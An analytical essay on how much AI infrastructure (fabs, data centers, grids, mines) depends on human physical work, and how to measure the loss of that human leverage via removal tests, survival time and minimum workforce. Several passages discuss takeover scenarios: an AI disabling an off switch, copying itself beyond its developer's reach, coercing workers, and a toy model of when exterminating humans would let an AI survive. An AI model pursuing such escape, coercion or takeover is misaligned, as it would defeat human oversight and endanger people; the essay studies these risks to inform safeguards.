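# Measuring the end of human physical leverage over AI infrastructure

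## Why AI systems depend on human physical work

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software, so it needs working hardware. Chips in data centers compute every chatbot answer, and they stop working without electricity. People built those data centers, connected them to the grid, and still replace most of what breaks in them. The *AI stack* is everything physical that AI needs to keep running and growing: mines, chip factories, data centers, power plants, the grid, and the robots and people who tend them.

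Because AI systems need human physical work, the people who do it have leverage over AI, whether or not anyone can control what the software does. Robots could gradually take over this work, weakening that leverage, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### The AI stack, layer by layer

AI systems depend first on electricity. A large data center, a building full of computers, can draw as much power as a city, day and night. The power arrives over high-voltage lines and through transformers. When a storm brings a line down, lineworkers drive to the break, go up in a bucket truck and splice or replace the cable.

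Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and chips slow down or shut off within minutes if nothing carries the heat away. Many newer AI servers pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, and the liquid releases the heat outside the room. Pumps wear out, filters clog and hose fittings leak. To fix a leak, a technician has to find it, close a valve and change the part.

The servers stand in racks, connected by thousands of optical cables. Technicians replace dead components, or unplug a cable, clean its tip and plug it back in. Cables between sites also need human work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee mention workers who climb telephone poles to replace fiber and others who squeeze through crawl spaces to connect it.

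Chips come from fabs, factories that print circuits onto thin silicon discs called wafers. Fabs are among the most automated factories, and in the leading ones overhead carriers move the wafers between machines. But fabs still need workers to repair the machines day and night, and these workers also know things that nobody has written down. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, describes thousands of workers in Taiwan who each know that one particular machine needs certain settings to avoid a certain fault. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs.

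The machines inside a fab come from yet another industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Its technicians assemble each one in a clean room, take it apart for shipping, and put it back together in the customer's fab.

AI hardware also depends on raw materials, including copper for wiring, very pure quartz for making wafers, and many other metals and gases. Mines use a lot of heavy machinery, some of it driverless, but machinery that handles 99% of a job still needs someone on site to do the rest. Lee says that if a fab needs a material from a mine in Chile, there has to be a person at that mine.

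Robots might one day maintain the rest of AI infrastructure, but for now they need human work themselves. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported on a robot that the company Physical Intelligence had taught to turn a sock inside out. People steered the robot through the task by hand until they had 176 good examples, about eight hours of data. Agility Robotics had robots whose legs failed when they crouched and worked again when they stood up. A circuit board had flexed slightly with each step until, after thousands of steps, crouching pulled a cable loose.

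Clara Collier, who moderated the *Asterisk* conversation, found it hard to separate the chips and energy that serve AI from the rest of the economy, since companies at every layer of the supply chain buy parts from suppliers who buy parts from other suppliers. A count of the people who work in data centers and fabs therefore leaves out most of the people AI depends on.

### Human physical leverage

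*Human physical leverage* is people's ability to stop or degrade AI by withholding the physical work it needs. It is easy to confuse with other kinds of control, but people can have one without the other.

With an off switch, one person with access can stop the machines by opening a breaker or sending a command. Human physical leverage depends on people withholding work, and it acts slowly because a data center whose staff have walked out keeps running until enough parts have failed. It also requires the people who could fill in to stay away. A data center maintained entirely by robots, with robot-run suppliers, could still have a working off switch. But if the switch failed or an AI system disabled it, people would have no backup, because the data center would not need their work.

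Legal authority to close a data center is different from the physical ability to do so. A government may have that authority, but it still needs people to carry out the order. Repair crews have no right to shut a data center down, but they can do it as a group by refusing to work.

Developers also control the software, which includes the passwords, the permissions and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). If a model copied itself onto servers its developer couldn't reach, the developer would lose that control, but the copy would still run on hardware that somebody has to power, cool and repair.

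So a company could improve its shutdown procedures in the same year that human physical leverage fell, and the improvement would not reveal the fall. Leverage is also only an ability, and having it doesn't mean people would ever manage to use it together.

### Self-sufficient AI

Human physical leverage over AI infrastructure would reach zero if AI systems became a "completely self-sufficient AI population", a term Ajeya Cotra used in January 2026. Cotra forecasts AI progress and works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Such a population includes the AI systems and the physical infrastructure behind them, including chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots able to build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human had suddenly died.

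The definition requires more than survival. Just to stay powered on, the AIs would have to run many robots to repair and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings. To multiply, they could start by making their own code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, and build data centers and new power plants. Over longer periods, Cotra adds, they would also need to find new materials as old ones ran short and protect against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

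Cotra proposed this milestone because she was tired of arguments about "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The writer Dean Ball had recently claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, was basically AGI. Cotra disagreed, but she didn't think the dispute was worth much. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", and people interpret such phrases very differently. There is less room for interpretation in asking whether the machines would keep running if all humans died.

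Cotra's other reason, which matters more here, comes from her research on whether AI could take over the world. One fear is that AI systems with bad goals would kill everyone. They would have to be self-sufficient first, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". The milestone therefore marks the earliest point at which an AI could wipe out humanity and survive.

A small mathematical model, *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, puts this reasoning into three equations. *H* stands for human industrial capacity, *M* for industry that machines run without people, and *C* for computing hardware in working order:

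$$\frac{dH}{dt} = r_H H(1-H) - D(M)\,H$$

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = r_M\, C\, S(H,M)\,(1-M) - \delta_M M$$

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r_C\,\bigl(S(H,M) - C\bigr)$$

*S* is the industrial support available to the AI, which depends on both human and machine industry. *D* is the damage that the AI does to human industry, and the *r* terms set how fast things grow or adjust. Under the third equation, working hardware gradually moves toward the level of support. If the AI attacks while machine industry is still small, human industry collapses, support falls, and hardware declines with it. New machine industry grows in proportion to *C* times *S*, so its growth stalls just when the AI needs it, while ordinary wear, the last term of the second equation, keeps reducing what already exists. If the AI waits until *M* is large, it can survive. The model's numbers are illustrative, so it shows why attacking early would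 fail but can't be used to estimate how soon machine industry could be large enough for the AI to survive.

AI systems' dependence on human physical work protects people less than it seems to. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep robust control while still relying on people for key physical tasks, by manipulating or coercing the people they needed. An AI that needs human labor has a reason to keep some people alive, but that need alone doesn't give it a reason to leave them in charge. She therefore warns against waiting until AI systems are self-sufficient before putting safeguards in place.

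Cotra also distinguishes what AI can do from where people have deployed it. Self-sufficiency requires both the ability and the machinery in place. An AI system might be able to run every power plant on Earth through robots, while people still ran the plants because no one had installed the robots. If everyone died the next day, that AI might struggle to build the robots in time, though Cotra allows that it might find a clever way around the problem.

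Cotra doesn't expect a long gap between machines being able to do the physical work and being installed to do it. AI companies and chipmakers have strong reasons to automate themselves, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them more than a couple of years once the abilities existed. She calls this an open research problem. Skeptics about robots have the most reason to reject this part of her argument, because it assumes that installing machines across mines, fabs and grids is quick.

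### How soon

In the same January essay, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and probably would within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, AI would probably keep growing and evolving for centuries.

Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of this happening within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. When Cotra and Lee compared their reasons, much of their disagreement was about what limits robots today.

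Cotra leans toward thinking that software limits robots more than hardware does. Companies already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and in her view better software could make them useful quickly. She expects companies to automate the physical and software sides of AI in parallel. Some AI systems would be trained directly on the physical tasks that hold up chip production, because it would be profitable. Others would be good at learning new jobs. They would read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error. This ability to learn is also her answer to Lee's worry about the unwritten knowledge in Taiwan's fabs.

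Lee thinks robot bodies that match human ones are a long way off. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the force a task needs, and a human body runs for decades and heals when cut. He contrasts this with a robot that costs a million dollars, works for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. Even with a prototype that matched people in every way, he estimates it would take another ten to twenty years to reach the 100 million or billion cheap, easily repaired robots he thinks the job requires.

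Lee bases this view on his experience of writing about machines that seemed nearly ready. Six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's sidewalk robots, boxes on wheels that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are not everywhere, and Lee can't name any breakthrough that they were missing. He suspects a mixture of reliability problems, maintenance labor and thin profits. He tells a similar story about the robotaxi company Waymo, whose software handled 99% of situations ten years ago but took far longer than people expected to handle the rest.

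Sidewalk delivery may be a poor guide to chip factories, though. Food delivery has thin margins, while AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. Cotra expects that shortage to create strong pressure to automate. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but he isn't sure that labor is the constraint. Robots that carry boxes won't help much if the shortage is of expertise.

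Evidence from later in 2026 partly supports each of them. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Physical Intelligence's robots had managed 10 of 15 household challenges within three and a half months of the list's publication, which surprised the roboticist who wrote it. By August, Generalist had a model that could learn a new task from a single human demonstration. The software is improving quickly, but the household robots succeeded only 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on nearly every task. The hardware lags as well. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, could work for five to fifteen minutes before it needed ten minutes to cool down. The newsletter concluded that useful humanoids are many years away, maybe decades.

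Building enough robots is a separate obstacle from making one that works. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) assume that robots can already do most manual work. Copying software costs almost nothing, but each robot has to be manufactured, so output would still depend on how fast companies could build factories and obtain components.

Cotra's later writing points toward shorter timelines. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) judged that her January software forecasts were already much too conservative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (November 2026) discussed a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, probably in large part because AI was doing more of the research. She called this the most important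 update on AI risk in a couple of years. Both pieces of evidence come from software and research, where progress does not require mines or power lines.

In other forecasts from the same month, the date depends heavily on the milestone chosen. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. It could come while people still do nearly all the physical work in the stack. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

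Cotra does see a path from automated research to automated industry. In a later 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that AI will master AI research first, and that the resulting systems will learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would then mainly be deploying AI in enough places and manufacturing enough actuators, the motors and other devices that let a machine move things. Lee expects this last step to take decades. If he is right, faster research would make the step start sooner but do much less to shorten it.

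### What an outsider could observe

None of these dates shows how much AI systems depend on human physical work today. Cotra expects an unclear period before self-sufficiency, when robots work throughout the stack, people still do scattered tasks, and no one is sure how replaceable those people are. Human physical leverage could gradually disappear during that period without any single event to mark the loss. What could someone outside the AI companies observe between now and self-sufficiency?

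Both forecasters name indicators they would track. Lee would track the number of humanoid robots, what they can do, and above all what they cost and how easily people can repair them. He thinks humanoids matter more than other robots because a specialized machine usually needs a human to feed it parts and fix it. Cotra would like graphs of the quality of robot hands and the rate at which factories produce humanoids. She also wants somebody to map which tasks people and machines do across the whole stack, and to track how many people AI still needs.

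No such map is publicly available, so the practical candidates are narrower measures of single parts of the stack: the share of data-center technician work that robots do, the number of robots built per worker in robot factories, the hours that fabs and power plants run with nobody on site, and the amount of grid repair that machines do on their own.

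## What the indicators are trying to measure

Each of these four measures is a proxy for what would happen to AI infrastructure if people stopped working on it, which is harder to observe. In the *removal test*, we ask directly how much output a facility or industry would lose, and how soon, if all the people working there left.

### Three ways to read the removal test

*Retained output* is the fraction of normal output that continues after people leave, at a stated time after they go. If $Y(0)$ is normal output and $Y(t)$ is output $t$ days later, retained output is

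$$R(t) = \frac{Y(t)}{Y(0)}$$

A measure of how well a data center runs without people has to state how long they have been gone, because a data center whose technicians left an hour ago still runs at nearly 100% of normal output. *Survival time* is how long a facility can run without people before its output falls below a stated level, such as half of normal. The *minimum workforce* is the smallest number of people who could sustain a given population of AI systems.

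These readings can look very different for the same facility. A power plant might run untouched for six weeks and then shut down because of a clogged filter, though two people could have kept it running indefinitely. Its retained output would be 100% after a month and zero after a year. Its survival time would be six weeks, and its minimum workforce would be two.

For workers considering a strike, 100% retained output after a month means that a month-long strike would achieve nothing. Survival time is how long they would have to hold out. The minimum workforce is how many replacements it would take to break the strike.

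### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra named three thresholds that a sector could cross as machines take over its work. At *adequacy*, the machines can just barely produce some output without people. At *parity*, removing the AIs starts to reduce output more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because someone who wants to win as many games as possible per dollar does best with a computer alone. A human working with the computer can only match its results by deferring to it on every move.

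Cotra illustrates adequacy with farm machinery. She thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters. But if no human could do farm work, the machines would sit idle and yields would fall by 100%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because farming depends on both people and machines. Farming has therefore not reached adequacy, even after centuries of mechanization, and Cotra says the same of every major sector so far.

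She applies the thresholds to AI research and to "AI production", which is roughly the AI stack. Adequacy and supremacy are the informative thresholds for human physical leverage. Below adequacy, people can stop the whole sector by withholding their work for long enough, whereas past supremacy, withholding it would help the AI.

Parity is a poor guide to leverage because it compares the loss from removing machines with the loss from removing people, and these can both be large. Suppose removing the machines from a chip factory would cut output by 95%, and removing the people would cut it by 80%. The factory has passed parity, but its workers could still cut output by 80% if they all stopped working.

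The machines must also be able to sustain their output for it to count as adequate. Otherwise, any warehouse with a full stockroom and an automatic loading dock would qualify for the few days before its stock ran out.

### Why an automated share is a different quantity

The most natural indicator of automation is the share of the work that machines do. If task $i$ would take a person $h_i$ hours and machines do a fraction $a_i$ of it, the hours-weighted share is

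$$S = \frac{\sum_i h_i a_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

Suppose a facility has twenty indispensable tasks of equal length. Machines do nineteen of them completely and people do the twentieth, so the share $S$ is 95%. If the people leave, the twentieth task stops and everything else eventually stops too, which makes retained output zero in the long run.

The weights can make this worse. If the human task takes one hour in every thousand, $S$ is 99.9% but long-run retained output is still zero. Automating that task would raise $S$ by only 0.1 percentage points while raising retained output from zero to 100%.

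Survival time in this example depends on when the twentieth task is next due. If the task is clearing jams that happen every few hours, the facility stops the same day. If it is replacing a part every ninety days, the facility could run for up to ninety days, and for forty-five on average if the people leave at a random moment. Spare parts already in place would extend that time. An operator could therefore lengthen survival time a great deal by making the human task rarer, without automating any of it.

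The result changes if tasks can substitute for one another. Economists describe how easily they can do so with the *elasticity of substitution*, written $\sigma$. If $y_i$ is how much of task $i$ gets done relative to normal, a standard formula for output, also relative to normal, is

$$Y = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When $\sigma$ is very large, more of one task fully makes up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, production follows a fixed recipe, which economists call a Leontief function, and the scarcest task sets the output. For the twenty-task facility after everyone has left, with the nineteen automated tasks still running normally, the formula gives these values:

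| How far tasks can replace each other | Retained output if machines cannot do the twentieth task | Retained output if machines do it at a tenth of the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 95% | 95.5% |
| Fairly easily ($\sigma$ = 2) | 90% | 93% |
| With difficulty ($\sigma$ = 0.3) | 0% | 35% |
| Not at all (fixed recipe) | 0% | 10% |

An automated share equals retained output only in the top row of the column where the machines can't do the last task at all. In the third row, making the other nineteen machines infinitely fast would raise the 35% only to 36%.

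### Which case is realistic

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a baseline $\sigma$ of 0.3. They call the tasks in such an economy "weak links", an idea they trace partly to the economist Michael Kremer. His version is called O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

One meta-analysis puts the average elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond by changing which tasks they automate. They also note that a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace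 other inputs, its share should have grown as it became cheaper and more plentiful.

This is good evidence that tasks are complements across a whole economy. It is weaker evidence about a facility that has lost all its people, because the estimates come from ordinary changes in prices and quantities, none of which reduced an input to zero.

The COVID-19 lockdowns came closer to a removal test. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) modeled the British economy as 55 industries that buy from one another. When each industry needed all its inputs in fixed proportions, severe shocks made nearly the whole modeled economy collapse. Official statistics count restaurants as an input to steelmaking, presumably because of canteens and business lunches, so under this rule closing restaurants would stop steel production. The usual formulas with easier substitution allowed too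 much of it, letting a steelworks replace its iron with energy or even restaurant meals.

To get around this, Pichler and colleagues had the survey firm IHS Markit ask industry analysts whether each industry could keep producing for two months without a given input. The analysts scored each input 1 if critical, 0 if not and 0.5 if in between. The model then applied the fixed recipe to the critical inputs and ignored the others. In May 2020 an early version predicted that British output would fall by 21.5% in the second quarter, and the later official estimate was 22.1%. Both extremes did badly, but other mixtures of shock size and rigidity fitted the data about as well as this one, so the close match doesn't single out this way of dividing inputs.

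The analysts' question also applies to tasks inside a data center or a fab. Some human tasks, such as fixing a coolant leak, are critical within hours, while others, such as repainting a steel roof, can wait for years. Realistically, then, production follows a fixed recipe for the critical tasks and has some slack in the rest. More tasks become critical over longer periods, because rust eventually gets through an unpainted roof. If a facility has automated 95% of its work and the remaining 5% is painting, it might retain nearly all its output for two months without human workers, but probably not for twenty years.

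*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) draws the same lesson for labor markets. Many indices of how exposed jobs are to AI average the risk across tasks. When tasks are complements, these indices overstate how many people machines will displace, so Gans and Goldfarb recommend looking at the structure of bottlenecks instead. In their model, partial automation can raise workers' income because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Physical leverage could behave the same way for a while. If machines triple a fab's output and one human task is still critical, a walkout by the people who do that task stops three times as much production as it would have before.

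### How many people AI needs

Cotra's favored indicator is the minimum workforce needed to keep AI systems running, rather than an average. In the *Asterisk* conversation, Cotra and Lee discussed a detailed map of the AI stack that would show how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AI systems. Cotra would start with questions such as how physically automated TSMC is now. From the map she would derive one number and track it over time: "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?" The people left after subtracting that number are the minimum workforce, which she guesses is tens of millions today. She cares whether it is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because a small enough group could consist of people an AI had coerced or won over.

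Cotra asked Lee to consider a thousand unskilled workers who wore head cameras and took directions from an AI through earpieces. Lee agreed that such a society would be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hoped people would refuse to live in it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of workers. He pointed out that if a thousand human bodies were enough, the AI could manage with humanoid robots that broke down every week, since it could constantly replace them.

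Cotra then clarified that she meant millions of robots, with perhaps thousands of people doing leftover jobs, like the person in a nearly fully automated factory who picks things up and puts them down. Lee still said no, because people have to be where the work is, and the work is spread over the whole world. He wasn't sure whether the total was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

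This scattering can greatly increase the minimum workforce. Keeping one person on hand around the clock takes about four workers, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time job covers about 40 of them. If 10,000 remote sites each need one person on hand, the minimum workforce is about 42,000, even if each worker has only a few minutes of real work a day. Such a system would still score well over 99% on an hours-weighted share. Longer survival times also reduce the minimum workforce, because a crew that has a week to respond can look after many sites.

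Lee's other objection is that the last 1% of a job may stay human. He expects companies to use specialized robots, which are cheaper and more durable than humanoids, for 95 to 99% of a job. They would hire a person for the rest and then scale up that combination. If machines take over 99% of the hours of work that go into each chip and the industry makes a hundred times as many chips, it still needs as many workers as before. Lee therefore watches humanoids, because rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest to him that people were keeping an essential role.

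Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will probably take over the scattered jobs, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. She also thinks specialized machines could greatly shrink the minimum workforce before then. If some kind of automation did not keep spreading through the stack, she would take that as a sign of slower progress. She concedes that Lee might be right about the final step, which may require fully humanoid robots "or something more exotic".

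Cotra and Lee disagree about how low the minimum workforce could go while people were still needed at all. Cotra can imagine it falling to thousands, while Lee thinks even a heavily automated stack would need far more. Their figures of tens of millions are both guesses made in conversation. They don't show agreement, because Cotra's figure is for today and Lee's is for a future in which an AI directs the workers.

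Mapping projects since then have covered parts of what Cotra wants. Globaia publishes an online atlas of the physical supply chain behind AI, from raw materials up to AI services. It has 109 stages, 213 dependencies between them and 394 real sites, and it marks 32 chokepoints where one company, country or place controls most of the world's supply. Somebody could use it as a list of places to start counting people. *AI Supply Chains*, from the research organization FAR.AI, is about dependence on particular companies and models, such as GPT and Claude.

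Partial counts of workers also exist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI: US Needs More Construction Workers, Electricians* reports on an analysis that OpenAI commissioned of its own building plans. The analysis estimated that data centers and energy infrastructure would need the equivalent of 20% of the current US skilled-trades workforce over five years. These electricians, plumbers and ironworkers are building new capacity, and most of them could leave without affecting the AI systems that already run. Anyone estimating the minimum workforce therefore has to specify whether it is for an AI population that is growing or one that is only being kept running.

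Governments have tried to count essential workers before. *The Prioritization of Critical Infrastructure for a Pandemic Outbreak* (2007), a report by the US president's National Infrastructure Advisory Council, estimated how many workers the country needed to keep vital services going, so that officials could decide who should get vaccines first. It counted 16.9 million, of whom 12.4 million were in the top tier. For electricity it counted 375,000, with 50,000 in the top tier, so the count varied by a factor of more than seven depending on whether "essential" meant all of these workers or only the top tier.

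The method was also weak. The council's study group received responses to 29% of its 518 surveys, and three sectors supplied 90% of those responses. For the chemical industry and commercial facilities, the top tier is exactly half of the total, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a count. Companies also had a reason to report high numbers, since workers counted as critical stood to get scarce medicine.

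A more recent count comes from within the AI supply chain, at Samsung Electronics, a South Korean company that makes memory chips and also manufactures chips for other firms. In May 2026, when its unions were about to begin an 18-day strike, a court ordered them to leave enough staff in place to keep the plants safe and prevent damage and spoiled wafers. The company said this would take 7,087 people a day, according to The Financial News' *Samsung Electronics tells union that 7,087 essential workers would be needed* (2026). That total included 2,396 people for safety duties, among them an AI data center team, and 1,109 to protect its foundry, or contract-manufacturing, business.

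The union read the same ruling differently, saying that weekend or holiday staffing, fewer than 7,000 people, would be enough (Financial News, 2026). Samsung benefited from a higher number and the union from a lower one, because everyone on the list had to come to work. Both sides were counting the people needed to prevent damage to idle equipment, which is fewer than normal production would require.

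### What a good indicator would have to do

An indicator of human physical leverage should first of all track *indispensability*, meaning that it should change when, and only when, people become easier to do without. The hours-weighted share fails badly at this in the twenty-task facility. GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from realistic job tasks with the help of hundreds of experts, has a similar problem. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.2 matched the experts soon after the test came out, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* explains why this keeps happening. People choose proxy tests such as the bar exam because they are narrow and easy to score, but that narrowness lets a system pass without being able to do the job. The essay recommends milestones based on real work with real economic consequences.

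An indicator should also move early, which is in tension with the previous requirement. In the twenty-task facility, long-run retained output stays at zero until machines do all twenty tasks, then jumps to 100%, so even a perfect measurement of it would give no warning. The automated share rises steadily but is weak evidence of whether people are still needed. Survival time and the minimum workforce are more promising because both can change gradually while people remain indispensable.

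The final jump could also come suddenly in practice. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can take over an unbroken run, or "chain". A firm may then give AI a step that people do better because the steps on either side of it are automated. Their data fit this model, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighboring ones. If physical upkeep follows the same pattern, a robot could take over a human task surrounded by automated ones before the robot can do that task as well as a person.

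Outsiders need some way to check an indicator. The company holds the data that would settle most questions about a fab, such as who attended to which machine and how often, so an indicator based on that data depends on the company's willingness to share it. Public evidence such as job postings, staffing rules or equipment sales is cruder, but it has some value because outsiders can check it without the company's help.

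An indicator should also be hard to game. Samsung and its union both offered defensible numbers by choosing different baselines. Similar choices arise with every indicator here. A data center could move its technicians to a contractor's payroll, or a power plant could count as unattended while people ran it from a control room in another city. A fixed written definition helps, particularly one that covers remote staff and suppliers.

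### Could planned absences measure retained output?

The most direct way to find out whether a facility needs people is to run it without them. Samsung came close to doing this on the night of April 23, 2026, a month before a planned strike. *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (Jin, 2026) reports that many workers went to a protest and then skipped the 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. shift. According to the union, foundry production fell by 58% and memory production by 18%. TrendForce reported a 74.3% fall on one line at the Giheung site.

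These figures imply that over eight hours the foundry business kept about 42% of its output, memory 82% and the Giheung line 26%. Some workers stayed, so output with nobody there could have been lower. However, the numbers came from a union that wanted the losses to look large, and Samsung declined to comment. Memory may have kept more of its output because its lines need fewer people than foundry lines, or because fewer memory workers joined the protest. The reports give no attendance figures that would separate the two explanations. The figures also measure how many wafers moved through the plant, and wafers spend weeks in a fab, so one night's movement is a poor guide to how many working chips come out at the end.

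The longer strike would have been far more informative, but RTÉ's *Samsung union suspends planned strike after reaching tentative pay deal* (2026) reported that the union called it off just before nearly 48,000 members were due to walk out. Samsung had already begun "warm-down" procedures, feeding fewer wafers into its lines (Fortune, 2026). This protects the wafers, but output then falls because managers reduced it, so an observer can no longer tell how long the lines would have run by themselves.

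Cost is another obstacle, because no company would accept the losses from a strike just to produce a statistic. Industry estimates in Fortune put the possible losses from the Samsung strike at 30 to 100 trillion won (roughly $20 billion to $67 billion). All About Industries' *Dispute Over Bonus Payments Leads to General Strike at Samsung* added that production might need two or three more weeks to recover afterward, because automated lines have to be restarted and stabilized.

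Organizations do run smaller absence trials. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) tells US banks to keep employees in sensitive jobs away from their duties for at least two weeks in a row, because most frauds require the wrongdoer's constant presence. The guidance covers work done "either physically or through electronic access", and a data center trial would need the same wording to exclude technicians who log in from home. But the bank has another employee do the absent person's work, which tests whether that individual is indispensable. A trial of whether automation can do the job would have to leave the post empty.

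Google goes further with its own systems. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes an annual company-wide disaster test that lasts several days. According to *Google Disaster Recovery Paper in ACM*, a blog post about the article, the organizers keep critical staff, experts and leaders from taking part, and accept some downtime and lost revenue. The tests turn up dependencies that nobody had listed. In one simulated earthquake, several teams moved their services from a "destroyed" data center to their own workstations, which worked until the organizers cut off the office campus too.

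Even a well-run trial can only reveal tasks that fall due while it lasts. If a facility's one remaining human task comes up every ninety days, a two-week trial that starts at random has about a 16% chance of including it. The other 84% of such trials would record a retained output of 100% for a facility that cannot run for half a year without people. During a trial at one site, people elsewhere also keep working, so the grid stays up and spare parts keep arriving. Good results from testing every site separately would therefore not show that the whole stack could survive without people.

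There is also little reason to attempt a trial when machines first become able to do the work. Cotra expects that nobody will be sure when AI reaches adequacy in AI research, because nobody would hand the work over to machines that could only just do it. The same is probably true of fabs and power plants.

A cheaper design would measure only survival time, not retained output. The staff would leave the site but stay within reach, and the operator would record how long it takes before something critical needs a person. The staff would then return before output suffers. The result would be a minimum survival time, since the site might have run longer without harm. The operator would have to define what counts as critical in advance and ban extra maintenance in the weeks before the trial. With those rules, an inspector could repeat the trial at the same site every year to see whether survival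 time was increasing.

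## The share of data-center technician work done by robots

Within the AI stack, repair robots may have their best early chance in data centers, where the work is indoors and well lit, the racks look alike, and the owners can afford expensive machines. The share of technicians' work done by robots is therefore a natural indicator. It would start rising early, but like any automated share, it could reach 95% while people remained indispensable. Its value depends heavily on which work the total includes and what counts as done by a robot.

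### What technicians do

A significant fraction of the hardware failures in a large data center happen in the network. Many of its longer links run over optical fiber, with a *transceiver* at each end, a plug-in module that converts electrical signals into light and back. When a link fails, or "flaps" between working and losing data, Microsoft's technicians try the easiest fix first. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe the usual order:

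1. Reseat the transceiver, which means pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This reboots it and may improve the electrical contact.
2. Clean the transceiver and the end of the fiber, then inspect both. A fast link may use eight fibers in one cable, and the technician has to check each of them.
3. Replace the transceiver.
4. Replace the cable, which usually means laying new fiber in the trunks beside and above the racks.
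5. Replace the network card, line card or switch that the link plugs into.

If one step doesn't fix the link, the software opens a new ticket for the next step, so one fault can produce several tickets. Repairs usually take days, or hours if urgent. Technicians also cause some faults, because moving cables to reach one part can disturb the links beside it.

Technicians also work on the servers. The job posting *Data Center Technician II, Engineering Field Services* lists lifting, pushing and pulling among the duties, along with night, weekend and holiday shifts. Its preferred qualifications include experience repairing IT equipment at the component level.

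Data centers also need people to maintain the switchgear, batteries, backup generators, pumps and chillers that keep the servers powered and cool. The robots that companies are testing in server halls don't maintain any of this equipment. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed more than 800 data-center owners and operators, found that power problems remain the top cause of outages with a significant impact. More than half of the operators had trouble finding qualified candidates for open jobs, and the need for electrical skills was growing.

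Weighting the share by hours can understate the importance of short jobs. In one Microsoft outage reported by Data Center Dynamics, a voltage dip left cooling units needing a restart. Too few people were on site to restart them, so an automated system shut down the servers to keep them from overheating. Restarting a cooling unit may take a person only minutes, so it would add almost nothing to a share weighted by hours.

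### How many people a data center employs

Published staffing figures differ by a factor of twenty. Lightcast, a labor-market data company, reviewed several economic reports and found permanent staffs of 50 to 400 per data center. Brookings, a research institute, notes that large projects often promise only dozens to a few hundred permanent workers. But Pitcock (2026) gives a typical figure of more than a thousand per site in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*. Pitcock is a senior vice president at Oracle, which has a reason to quote high numbers to the communities where it builds.

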